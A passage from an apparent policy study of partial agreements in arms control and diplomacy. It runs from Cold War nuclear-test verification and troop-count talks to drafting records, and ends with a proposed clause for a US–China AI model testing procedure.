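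American officials knew about the problem. In 1965 they had set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1977 scientific advisers to the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested, so as not to risk underestimating any test. The government's own formula was secret, but with the two published formulas, half the correction would still make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like about 265 kilotons.

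During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on tests. Analysts considered their estimates accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Even with a perfect formula, half the measurements of a test at the limit would come out above it. Van der Vink and Paine argue that, with the best estimate of the correction, the few Soviet tests that still appeared to exceed the limit were within the expected scatter.

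Analysts can reduce the scatter by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If *Z* independent methods are each accurate to within a factor *K*, their average is accurate to within a factor of

*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*)

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 therefore reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. But averaging doesn't help if the conversion formula is wrong for the site. To correct the formula, the analysts needed data from Soviet explosions of known size. The treaty's original protocol promised data on two tests from each distinct area, but only once the treaty was ratified. Senators who doubted the measurements held up ratification, which also delayed the data that could have answered their doubts.

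### The Joint Verification Experiment and the 1990 protocol

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic measurement of underground nuclear tests with an American technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the engineers calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. This is a hydrodynamic method because it measures the shock wave while the rock still behaves like a fluid. The seismic method measures the much weaker shaking that follows, usually from far away.

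The Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But at 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as good as CORRTEX.

Van der Vink and Paine thought the administration preferred CORRTEX because it cannot detect secret tests and so would not help anyone who wanted a complete ban. Paine had a stake in the argument because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had placed its own seismic stations around the Soviet site. But he and van der Vink also quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues for this reason.

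Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories came to Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two governments decided to test the measurement methods on real explosions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*). The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with scientists from both countries present, according to a White House statement at the Reagan Library (1988). The second was at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

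CORRTEX reportedly measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The State Department said the test conformed to the treaty, and it was probably right, since the readings were within the method's margin of error. American officials had refused to give Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt. After the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had proved CORRTEX effective (Reagan Library, 1988).

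The 1990 protocol, published with the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), let each side measure the other's planned tests above 50 kilotons hydrodynamically, seismically or both ways. For tests above 35 kilotons, the verifying side could send inspectors to check the rock and the test conditions, but above 50 it had to choose between such an inspection and the hydrodynamic method. If the bomb's arrangement was unusual, the verifying side could demand a standard "reference test" for comparison.

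The protocol starts with 32 definitions. Inspectors needed these for their work, unlike the definitions in the nuclear powers' later glossary. The protocol also set up a commission, with a working group for each test that one side monitored. The US Senate consented to the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December.

The James Martin Center's *Lab-to-Lab* credits the experiment with making the protocol and ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was largely spurious and that the governments could have settled it years earlier. Both accounts can be true, because the experiment gave officials who had called Soviet tests violations a respectable way to change their position, but they took it only once relations with Moscow had improved. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before the treaty took effect,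 so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

### The troop count in Vienna

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna about reducing their forces in central Europe. The area covered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on NATO's side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the Warsaw Pact's. The West wanted to reduce the "disproportion" between the two sides, according to the CIA's *Current Issues in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) Negotiations* (1974), so the side with more soldiers would have to send more of them home.

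In 1976 the Warsaw Pact reported having 815,000 ground troops and 182,000 air force personnel, according to *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions*, an online encyclopedia article. That December the Dutch delegate told reporters that even an independent estimate of 925,000 Warsaw Pact ground troops was too low, and put NATO's ground troops at about 770,000 (*Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned*, The Press, 1976).

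If both sides had been required to come down to 700,000 ground troops, roughly the ceiling that NATO had proposed, NATO would have cut 70,000. The Warsaw Pact would have cut 115,000 by its own count and at least 225,000 by the Dutch delegate's. If the Pact had accepted the Western count, it would have accepted a much larger cut and admitted that its own published count was false.

NATO's own estimates were also open to dispute. A document released by the CIA shows that American officials were once told to reserve their position if an allied conference adopted totals for Warsaw Pact troops well above those agreed in June. Drafters could not solve this with better definitions alone, but definitions did matter. NATO's 1988 comparison of forces warned that different counting rules could produce different totals (Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*).

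The talks ended without a treaty. In January 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics" (Los Angeles Times, *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*). Twelve days later the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures for both alliances. These figures still differed from NATO's, but an American official called them "in the right ballpark" (Los Angeles Times, *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*).

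New talks opened in March and produced a treaty in 1990. It limited tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment instead of troops. An inspector can count tanks in a depot more easily than soldiers in a country, and the Soviet Union had by then decided to make large cuts anyway.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | Who produced the data | What an unwelcome number could cost | Result |
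|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | The United States, from one underground nuclear test | More inspections, or no treaty | Agreement, then a dispute within five months |
| Group of Scientific Experts | All the participants | Very little | A model for the 1996 treaty's network |
| Threshold treaty before 1988 | Mainly the United States, from a distance | An accusation of cheating | No ratification |
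| Joint Verification Experiment | Both sides, at both sites | Some embarrassment | A protocol with both methods |
| Vienna troop talks | Each side counted its own troops and estimated the other's | A much larger cut | No agreement |

The parties agreed on measurements most readily when both had helped produce the data. Scientists who have installed their own instruments at a rival's test site can still dispute the results, but they can't easily call them propaganda. In 1959 the Soviet experts had taken no part in the American explosions, so they looked for faults in the seismographs.

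It also helped if the parties could practise on something harmless. The seismologists improved their procedures on earthquakes for years before a treaty depended on them. The parties in Vienna had no such chance, because even the first number determined what each side would have to give up.

Parties also need a way to change the method. The 1958 report did not provide one. The seismologists, by contrast, expected each trial to expose faults and planned another to follow it. Governments A and B should therefore decide before the first test what kind of new evidence will require them to reopen the protocol, and who may present it.

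These procedures are not enough if a government doesn't want the larger agreement. The most successful results all came after 1985, when Soviet policy changed, and five cases are too few to show how much the procedures contributed. The best evidence that they mattered is the seismologists' work, which gave the treaty negotiators of the 1990s a tested design to start from.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

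An explosion of 150 kilotons releases the same energy whichever method observers use to measure it. The American and Soviet scientists could therefore get closer to the number they were arguing about with better instruments and calibration. An AI model's success rate depends on the test settings. In the invented cyber test, 15 and 40 per cent were both correct scores for the same model under different settings. A and B have to choose what to measure before they can judge whose measurement is accurate.

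Matching scores on a shared open model could still serve A and B as a calibration, like an explosion of known yield. The rock under Semipalatinsk hardly changes in a century, but a new model may respond quite differently to the same prompts, so the two governments would soon have to calibrate again.

Seismic waves also cross borders, so the United States could monitor Soviet nuclear tests for years without Soviet cooperation. The monitoring was sometimes poor, but it was good enough to show that tests had happened. Government B can similarly test a public model from A's country by buying access, although it will see only the version with safety filters. An unreleased model on a company's own computers gives off no signal that B can measure in this way.

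The greatest practical difference between nuclear and AI testing is who owns what is being tested. The two governments controlled the bombs and all the test sites named in the 1990 protocol (Nevada, Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya), so they could promise each other access. But private companies own most advanced AI models. Before Washington offered Beijing a joint test of an American company's unreleased model, it would need a law or a contract that obliged the company to take part. The company would also want to know what a Chinese engineer might learn from the test.

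AI negotiators have less time than the seismologists did. The seismologists took eight years to get from their first meeting to their first worldwide trial, and some AI benchmarks now stay useful for less than one. A and B would do better to run a rough joint test on a public model within months, and keep the same engineers together to correct it, than to wait for a perfect protocol.

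## Recording what has been agreed

Negotiators often accept a point in discussion but refuse to put it in writing. Once Governments A and B have run their joint test, for example, their engineers will want a written procedure so that they can repeat it. Their foreign ministries may still object to writing it down, even if nobody disputes its content.

### Why parties refuse to write it down

Some parties fear that the record will bind them. In December 1990 Bahrain's foreign minister signed the minutes of a meeting, and in 1994 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that those minutes were an international agreement.

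Others want to keep something to trade. If B insists on ten attempts at each network and A doesn't mind, A can still hold back its written consent until the talks on access go well.

A text also gives critics at home something to quote. Since 2023, American law has required the administration to send Congress its international agreements and its more important non-binding arrangements with other governments, so officials know that critics will see whatever they sign. After the September 2026 summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Having promised this, the administration will want any text with China to be short.

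Governments worry about precedent too. If the United States signed a testing procedure with China, the EU could quote it the next time an American company objected to a European test.

A record can also last longer than the talks that produced it. In July 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise on medium-range missiles in Europe during a walk in the mountains near Geneva. Each side would have had 75 launchers, and the United States would have given up its planned Pershing II missile. Both governments rejected the compromise. Newspapers reported it within months, revealing publicly that an experienced American negotiator thought his country could do without the Pershing II.

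A government can also use these reasons to hide that it has not really agreed. A mediator can test for this by offering a weaker form of record, such as an expressly non-binding text. A government that only fears being bound will usually accept it, while one that refuses every form of record probably objects to the substance.

### Drafts that stay open

Delegates can put disputed wording in square brackets and keep revising the draft from session to session, as with the rolling text in the weapons talks. But a delegation gives up nothing by adding a bracket. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, delegations added so many alternatives that the main negotiating text grew to about 200 pages, and ministers could not have used it to make decisions.

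A negotiator who lacks authority to commit the government can accept a text *ad referendum*, meaning subject to the government's approval. The drawback is that the negotiators have then shown each other their final positions, while either government can still ask for more.

Under a single undertaking, no agreement is final until the end of the talks. Governments declared in 1986 that the Uruguay Round of trade talks and its results would form a single undertaking, and a country that wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) eventually had to accept nearly all of the results together. The Colombian peace talks later used a similar rule. Such a rule protects a party that concedes something early, because the concession does not bind the party if it gets nothing in return.

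The rule is an obstacle to partial agreements, since the parties may finish one subject and still be unable to use the result. The trade negotiators foresaw this, and their 1986 declaration allowed governments to put early agreements into effect before the talks ended, either provisionally or permanently. They repeated the exception when they opened the Doha Round in 2001, and used it in 2013 for an agreement on customs procedures, after more than nine years of work on the subject. India then blocked the formal step needed to bring the agreement into force until it had better assurances about its public food stocks, and lifted its block in November 2014. The customs agreement took effect in 2017, although the Doha Round never produced the full package.

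A and B should therefore decide at the start whether their test procedure can take effect on its own. If they wait until the procedure is finished, the government that wants the test less can demand concessions in return for its consent, as India did.

### Statements that nobody signs

Only the chair has to approve a chair's summary. India issued one in March 2023, when the G20 foreign ministers could not agree on the war in Ukraine. India included two paragraphs on the war and noted in a footnote that Russia and China had not agreed to them. A chair's summary gives a meeting a written outcome even when participants cannot agree, but any participant can later call it the chair's opinion.

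A joint statement is a single text that the governments approve. It carries more weight than a summary, but its wording takes longer to agree. The United States and China shortened the argument in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which each side first set out its own views under its own name. In the English text, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain there is but one China. The English text of their 1979 communiqué used "acknowledges" again, but the Chinese text used *chengren* (承认), which a reader would normally take to mean "recognises". The two countries have disagreed about the American position ever since.

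In parallel national statements, each government publishes its own text and signs nothing. These statements are quick to produce, and neither side has to accept the other's vocabulary, but the governments have no single text to use in settling a later dispute.

### Signed texts that limit themselves

Governments often choose a memorandum of understanding when they want a signed text that is not a treaty. British and American drafters write "will" instead of "shall" and "participants" instead of "parties" to show that the memorandum is not legally binding. This is a convention among lawyers, and courts do not have to follow it.

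A without-prejudice clause lets parties cooperate on one matter without conceding another. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and three of the claims overlap. Under Article IV of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, no country gives up a claim by signing, and nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim. This let the parties agree on open scientific work and on inspections of each other's stations, even though they have still not settled who owns the land.

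The four powers that occupied Berlin reserved their positions on even more. They disagreed about whether their 1971 agreement covered the whole city or only its western half, so they wrote "without prejudice to their legal positions" and referred to "the relevant area". The agreement had no official German version. For the "ties" between West Berlin and West Germany, the West German translation used a word for bonds, and the East German one used a word closer to transport links. Even so, the agreement made travel to the city much easier.

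Drafters can put details that will go out of date in a technical annex with its own amendment rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals under special control in an annex, which states can change by a simpler procedure than the one for amending the convention itself. In 2019 they added nerve agents of the type used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England. An annex would suit an AI test because the test's details will also go out of date. The danger is that technicians may make a political change without noticing. For example, an update to the prompts that looks harmless could push a model over a threshold.

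### How a record becomes a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever they call it, so a memorandum, an exchange of letters or a set of minutes can be a treaty. China is a party to the convention. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

Qatar and Bahrain disagreed about the Hawar Islands, some shoals and their sea boundary, and the king of Saudi Arabia had tried for years to mediate. In 1987 both governments accepted his proposal to refer the disputed matters to the ICJ, but they couldn't agree on how to put the question. At a summit in Doha in December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their discussion. The minutes reaffirmed what the governments had agreed before, gave the king until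 May 1991 to find a solution, and provided that "the parties" could go to the Court after that. Qatar filed its case in July 1991.

Bahrain replied that it had signed only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister testified that he had meant to subscribe to a "statement recording a political understanding" and that he could not have intended a treaty, because Bahrain's constitution required a law for any treaty about territory. The Court looked at the text instead of his intentions. Besides summarising the discussion, the minutes listed commitments that the governments had accepted, so the Court held that the minister, having signed them, could not say afterwards that he had meant something weaker.

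That left the question of who could bring the case. The Arabic text called the parties *al-tarafan*, a form used for exactly two of something. Bahrain argued that the two had to go to the Court together, and it had insisted on this word in place of a draft that would have let either party go alone. In 1995 the Court decided by ten votes to five that Qatar could file by itself, and found the drafting history too fragmentary to change that. The minority thought Bahrain's amendment showed plainly what Bahrain had refused to accept. A drafter who wins a change in wording should therefore also get the reason for it in writing. Bahrain lost little in the end, since the Court awarded it the Hawar Islands in 2001.

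Greece had less success in 1978, when it relied on a communiqué that its prime minister and Turkey's had issued in Brussels without signing or initialling it. The ICJ knew of no rule that would stop a joint communiqué from being an international agreement, but it concluded from the wording and circumstances that the two leaders had not committed themselves to go to court.

Even an unwritten promise can bind a state, although the Vienna Convention does not cover it. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's plans for Greenland. In 1933 the ICJ's predecessor ruled that this answer bound Norway. Ihlen had written a minute of his reply, so nobody could dispute what he had said.

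The United States and China are unlikely to take a dispute over an AI test to the ICJ, because neither accepts the court's general jurisdiction. The cases still matter because government lawyers use them to advise ministers. A minister who hears that signed minutes can be a treaty may refuse to sign any unless the text rules this out.

### Offers made in talks that failed

The law gives some protection to parties that make concessions and then fail to agree. After the First World War, Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów. Germany and Poland negotiated about compensation, the talks failed, and Germany sued. In its 1927 judgment on jurisdiction, the ICJ's predecessor refused to take account of "declarations, admissions or proposals" that the two governments made in direct negotiations that did not lead to "a complete agreement".

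The word "complete" in the Chorzów rule is hard to apply to a partial agreement. Suppose A tells B during the talks that it could accept a threshold of 30 per cent, and they sign the test procedure but never agree on the threshold. A can argue that the talks on the threshold failed, so the rule keeps its offer out of evidence. B can answer that the talks succeeded and that the offer helps to explain what they signed. A would probably win, but one line in the agreement could avoid the argument. A rule of evidence would not, however, prevent B from disclosing the offer to the press.

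Mediators of disputes within a country work under firmer rules. The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that about a dozen American states have adopted, lets a party keep what people said in a mediation out of court, but this protection doesn't cover an agreement that all the parties have signed. A divorcing couple can therefore sign what they have settled about the children while they continue to argue about the house. A judge can see the signed agreement, and either of them can keep what they said in mediation about the house out of court.

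California law is stricter. It admits a signed settlement from a mediation as evidence only under certain conditions, for instance if the settlement says that it is binding or enforceable, or uses words to that effect. In *Fair v. Bakhtiari* (2006), business partners had ended a mediation by signing a handwritten list of settlement terms, the last of which sent any disputes to arbitration. The state's Supreme Court held that the arbitration term did not amount to a statement that the list was binding, so the partner who wanted to enforce the list could not use it as evidence.

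The ICJ enforced signed minutes that one minister had not thought binding, while the California court excluded a signed settlement because it did not say that it was binding. The parties in both cases could have prevented the dispute with one sentence on whether the document bound them. A and B would need that sentence more than the Californians did, because international mediation has no judge to exclude leaked material.

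### Agreed and unilateral statements in SALT I

In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), one government recorded its own reading of a term that the other had refused to define. On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement that froze the number of their land-based intercontinental missile launchers for five years. Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the agreement did not define "heavy".

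The negotiators attached three kinds of explanation: agreed statements, which the two heads of delegation initialled; common understandings, which recorded points that both sides had accepted during the talks; and unilateral statements, which each government made in its own name.

One agreed statement prevented either side from "significantly" increasing the dimensions of its missile silos. A common understanding explained that "significantly" meant more than 10 to 15 per cent. This was a real definition, but it still left room. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on the square of its diameter and on its depth. If an engineer increases both by 15 per cent, the volume grows by

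1.15² × 1.15 − 1 = 0.52, or 52 per cent.

If the diameter alone grows by 15 per cent, the volume increases by 32 per cent. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited the increase in volume itself to 32 per cent.

The American delegation had wanted a common definition of a heavy missile and did not get one. It recorded its regret in a unilateral statement and added that the United States would treat as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The Soviet Union was already developing a much larger missile, the SS-19, to replace the SS-11.

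Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that the agreement had a safeguard against replacing light missiles with bigger ones. When the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-19, critics accused it of cheating and the administration of misleading them. The State Department told the Senate in 1978 that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The United States had raised the matter in 1975 in the commission set up for such questions, and the two countries later left it to the SALT II negotiators, who defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the heaviest light missile in service. By then that was the SS-19, which the United States had wanted to exclude.

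The American statement was useful because it put the Soviet Union on notice and gave the Americans a text to raise in 1975. But it was not binding, and the administration had let Congress believe it was. The Americans handled a Soviet unilateral statement more carefully. When the Soviet delegation claimed a right to extra submarines if America's allies built more of theirs, the American delegation replied in writing that it did not accept the argument. If a government does not answer such a statement, the other side may later claim that it agreed.

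Even a mutual definition does not fully protect against later reinterpretation. The 1972 treaty on missile defences had an agreed statement about systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading under which the treaty allowed it to develop and test such systems in space. This infuriated senators who had approved the treaty on the old reading.

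### Two texts on one summit

The United States and China recorded their AI understandings of September 2026 in parallel national statements. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is the seventh of its eight points. The table compares the passages on AI, with the American wording as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

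| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
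| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly worked from a common draft and changed the name of the technology. The other differences are small. "By November" would have allowed a meeting in October, and "established" makes the dialogue sound finished.

The two governments' accounts of what they had agreed differed only on the name. Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. After the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. The White House, however, said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

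Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* noted that the Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the Americans' choice of term, and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed. China had agreed not to object to the American term, but it politely declined to adopt it and kept using its own.

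The arrangement works as long as both names mean the same thing, but neither passage includes a sentence establishing that. In English, "superintelligence" already had another meaning, a system far more capable than any human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published in November, uses "SI" for AI in general and then quotes a Meta executive who used "superintelligence" for something a thousand times smarter than people. An American official who wanted to avoid an awkward call could argue that today's agents are not superintelligent, so they can't cause an "SI incident". That would be a bad argument, given how the administration uses the term, but a sentence in each text equating the two names would have ruled it out.

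The governments did not define "incident" or publish who would answer a call or how soon one of them had to inform the other. The Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan, but the published sentence is not limited to those. Paul Triolo had expected in July that the talks would seek basic terms, such as what makes a model a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, but the passages on AI do not define any terms.

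Within days the two governments were describing the dialogue differently. Kratsios warned against global governance. On 28 September the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the UN should have the central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xi had proposed this during the talks, but it is not among the eight published points.

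The texts were still worth having because they publicly committed both governments to a dialogue and a channel, and either can now ask the other why the channel isn't open. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* valued the summit's modest steps because those steps created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. A negotiator who had held out for an agreed name and a definition of "incident" might have got neither text.

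### The Shenzhen meeting and an unwritten agreement

There is less on record from November. The evidence for the planned exchange on testing, the subject closest to an agreed protocol, is Bessent's speech of 10 November, because the September passages do not mention testing. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working.

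China published its account of the presidents' meeting the same day, 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but it attributes only to Xi the statement that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention testing, incidents or military decisions. The United States had not yet published its own account a day later, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

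On 20 November Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions from the same interview:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
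- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different promises. Suppose a general orders an air campaign and software then picks the targets every day. The first version requires a person to take part in each choice of target. Whether the second permits this arrangement depends on whether one day's strikes are a "major" action. The last permits it because the general launched the operation. None of the versions defines "involved", and a person who switches the system on in the morning is involved in some sense.

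No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, VOA reported. Udinmwen (2026) found on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Trump's own summary of the talks does not clarify it. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, in the same week that he rejected global regulation at the APEC summit.

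China's silence is weak evidence that Bessent was wrong. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) noted that Beijing's account of the meeting also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls. The presidents surely discussed some of these. The sentence about human control is consistent with what Bessent described. But he is the only official whose account of the military promise is on record, and he gave it while listing the trip's achievements.

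The governments could have written it down. On the same day in Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In November 2024, the American and Chinese governments had also both published Presidents Biden and Xi's agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was much narrower, and it is clear which decision it covers.

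The text is most likely missing because neither military wants a precise one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. American commanders have the same incentive. Liao also said that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

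Presidents can bind their countries by what they say, so a lawyer could compare the agreement with Ihlen's promise about Greenland. But Ihlen's words were on paper and both governments knew them, while the only public wording of this agreement comes from a minister who phrased it three ways. If the two governments want to keep the promise, they could write it into the action plan they have agreed to draw up, or into the memorandum on crisis communication that their militaries promised in September to conclude as soon as possible. The memorandum is the better place because officers would have to work with it.

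### A clause for a test procedure

For their cyber test, A and B need a text that fixes the procedure and leaves the wider dispute where it was. It could read:

> The participants have set out the procedure for the network test in Annex 1, version 1.0. Each will follow that version for every result it gives the other under this record, and will report any departure. The technical leads named in Annex 1 may change the procedure in writing, and version 1.0 stays in use until they do. Either participant may leave with 30 days' notice. This record does not define what any score means. Neither this record nor anything proposed while negotiating it affects a participant's position on thresholds, limits, duties, access or any matter outside Annex 1. This record creates no rights or obligations under international law. The participants will publish this text in both languages on the same day.

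The wording *"The participants … will"* follows the usual drafting of non-binding memoranda. Bahrain's experience suggests that choosing verbs carefully is not enough, so the text also needs a sentence explicitly stating its legal effect.

*Annex 1, version 1.0* records the choices that determine a score, such as the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating. The version number lets an engineer who reads a result two years later see which rules produced it.

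The wording *"every result it gives the other under this record"* leaves both governments free to test in other ways for their own purposes. Without it, A could accuse B of breaking the agreement if B ran a private test with 20 attempts.

*"Report any departure"* is included because something will go wrong in any long test, and a team that can admit that a server crashed has less reason to hide it.

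The clause "The technical leads … may change it in writing" keeps the test from going out of date while ministers are busy. This is safe only while no duty depends on the score. If A and B later adopt a threshold, they should tie it to a numbered version of the test and have ministers approve any change that could move a model across the threshold.

The wording "does not state what any score means" stops a company from advertising that two governments accept a low score as proof that its model is safe.

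The words "anything proposed while negotiating it" cover a case that the Chorzów rule does not, where talks end in a signed text. A's remark about a 30 per cent threshold therefore remains protected.

The words *"any matter outside Annex 1"* limit the reservation. If the drafters had written that nothing in the record affects a participant's position on any matter, B could claim that it had never accepted the procedure either.

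The two governments give up the most by including the phrase "creates no rights or obligations under international law", because neither can then claim a legal breach. That loss is bearable here because A can stop sending results if B ignores the procedure. If the two wanted a treaty, they would replace this disclaimer with a sentence on when the agreement enters into force.

Publishing the agreed text in both languages on the same day prevents differences like those that appeared after the September summit. Washington and Beijing would first have to address their different names for the technology, which they could do in a footnote: "The United States calls this technology super intelligence and China calls it artificial intelligence."

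## Judging the effect on the wider dispute

Suppose Governments A and B sign that clause and use their cyber test for a year. They can compare their scores to tell whether the procedure works. They will find it much harder to tell whether the agreement has brought them closer to agreeing on limits, access or enforcement, and it may even have moved them further apart.

### Ways to help and ways to harm

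A partial agreement can help by reducing uncertainty. If A fears that B's best model can break into most office networks, and joint tests show that it can break into only a few, A may drop a demand based on that fear. An observer would see A change its position and give the test result as the reason. If the result is alarming, A might demand more.

Another benefit is working contacts, since engineers who have run a test together know whom to call and whose word to trust. If these contacts make a difference, A and B should settle their second technical problem faster than their first, and their engineers should keep talking while their ministers quarrel.

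Negotiators may also reuse the agreement as an annex to a later treaty. This benefit is the easiest to check because anyone can compare the two texts.

The same agreement can do harm. If B wanted a common definition more than A did, A loses leverage in the talks on access by accepting it. A would probably notice this when those talks stalled, and might then try to reopen the definition.

A partial agreement can also reduce the pressure for a broader treaty, because ministers can point to it when voters ask what they have done. After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved nuclear tests underground, much of the public protest faded, although the tests continued. With AI, the signs of this would be fewer calls for binding limits and officials who cite the joint test when they reject such limits.

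If A and B can change the test only when both agree, they risk being stuck with an early version, since a government that benefits from it can block changes. Engineers on both sides would complain about the official test or run a better one privately.

Finally, a government can use an agreement as cover for inaction. In *Committing to Bargain*, Danneman (2013) pointed out that warring parties can build up their forces during talks, and so may ask for talks without intending to bargain. A government could similarly discuss tests while its companies trained the next model. It would attend every meeting but provide no staff or money for work between them.

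These signs can be hard to interpret. Fewer calls for a treaty could mean that the agreement has reduced the danger, or only that people have stopped worrying about it.

### What mediation studies count as success

Most of the statistical evidence comes from wars. The political scientist Jacob Bercovitch and his colleagues spent about fifteen years building a dataset of attempts to mediate international conflicts. Bercovitch and Lee used it to study 295 conflicts between 1945 and 1995. Mediators intervened in 171 of them, and the researchers found 1,583 separate attempts by searching newspapers and news archives. They counted an attempt as successful if it led to a ceasefire, a partial settlement or a full settlement.

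By this rule, a partial agreement counts as a success as soon as the parties reach it. Bercovitch and Lee said they measured the outcome of each mediation attempt, not of the whole conflict. There were about nine attempts per mediated conflict, so a single war could produce several successes and still be going on. Their figures therefore can't show whether partial settlements help end wars.

A comparison of mediators' methods listed "dealing with the simple issues first" as a procedural tactic and found that more forceful methods, such as proposing terms or threatening to withdraw, generally worked better. This is weak evidence against starting with simple issues, because the comparison covered whole strategies and did not test that tactic by itself.

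Later studies used finer measures. *Is There Method in the Madness of Mediation?* (Bercovitch and Gartner, 2006), which distinguished more outcomes than success and failure, found that forceful methods were effective in high-intensity disputes and procedural ones in low-intensity disputes. It also found that earlier mediation always affected the outcome of later attempts. So one round of talks influences the next, but the influence can be good or bad, since the earlier round may have failed.

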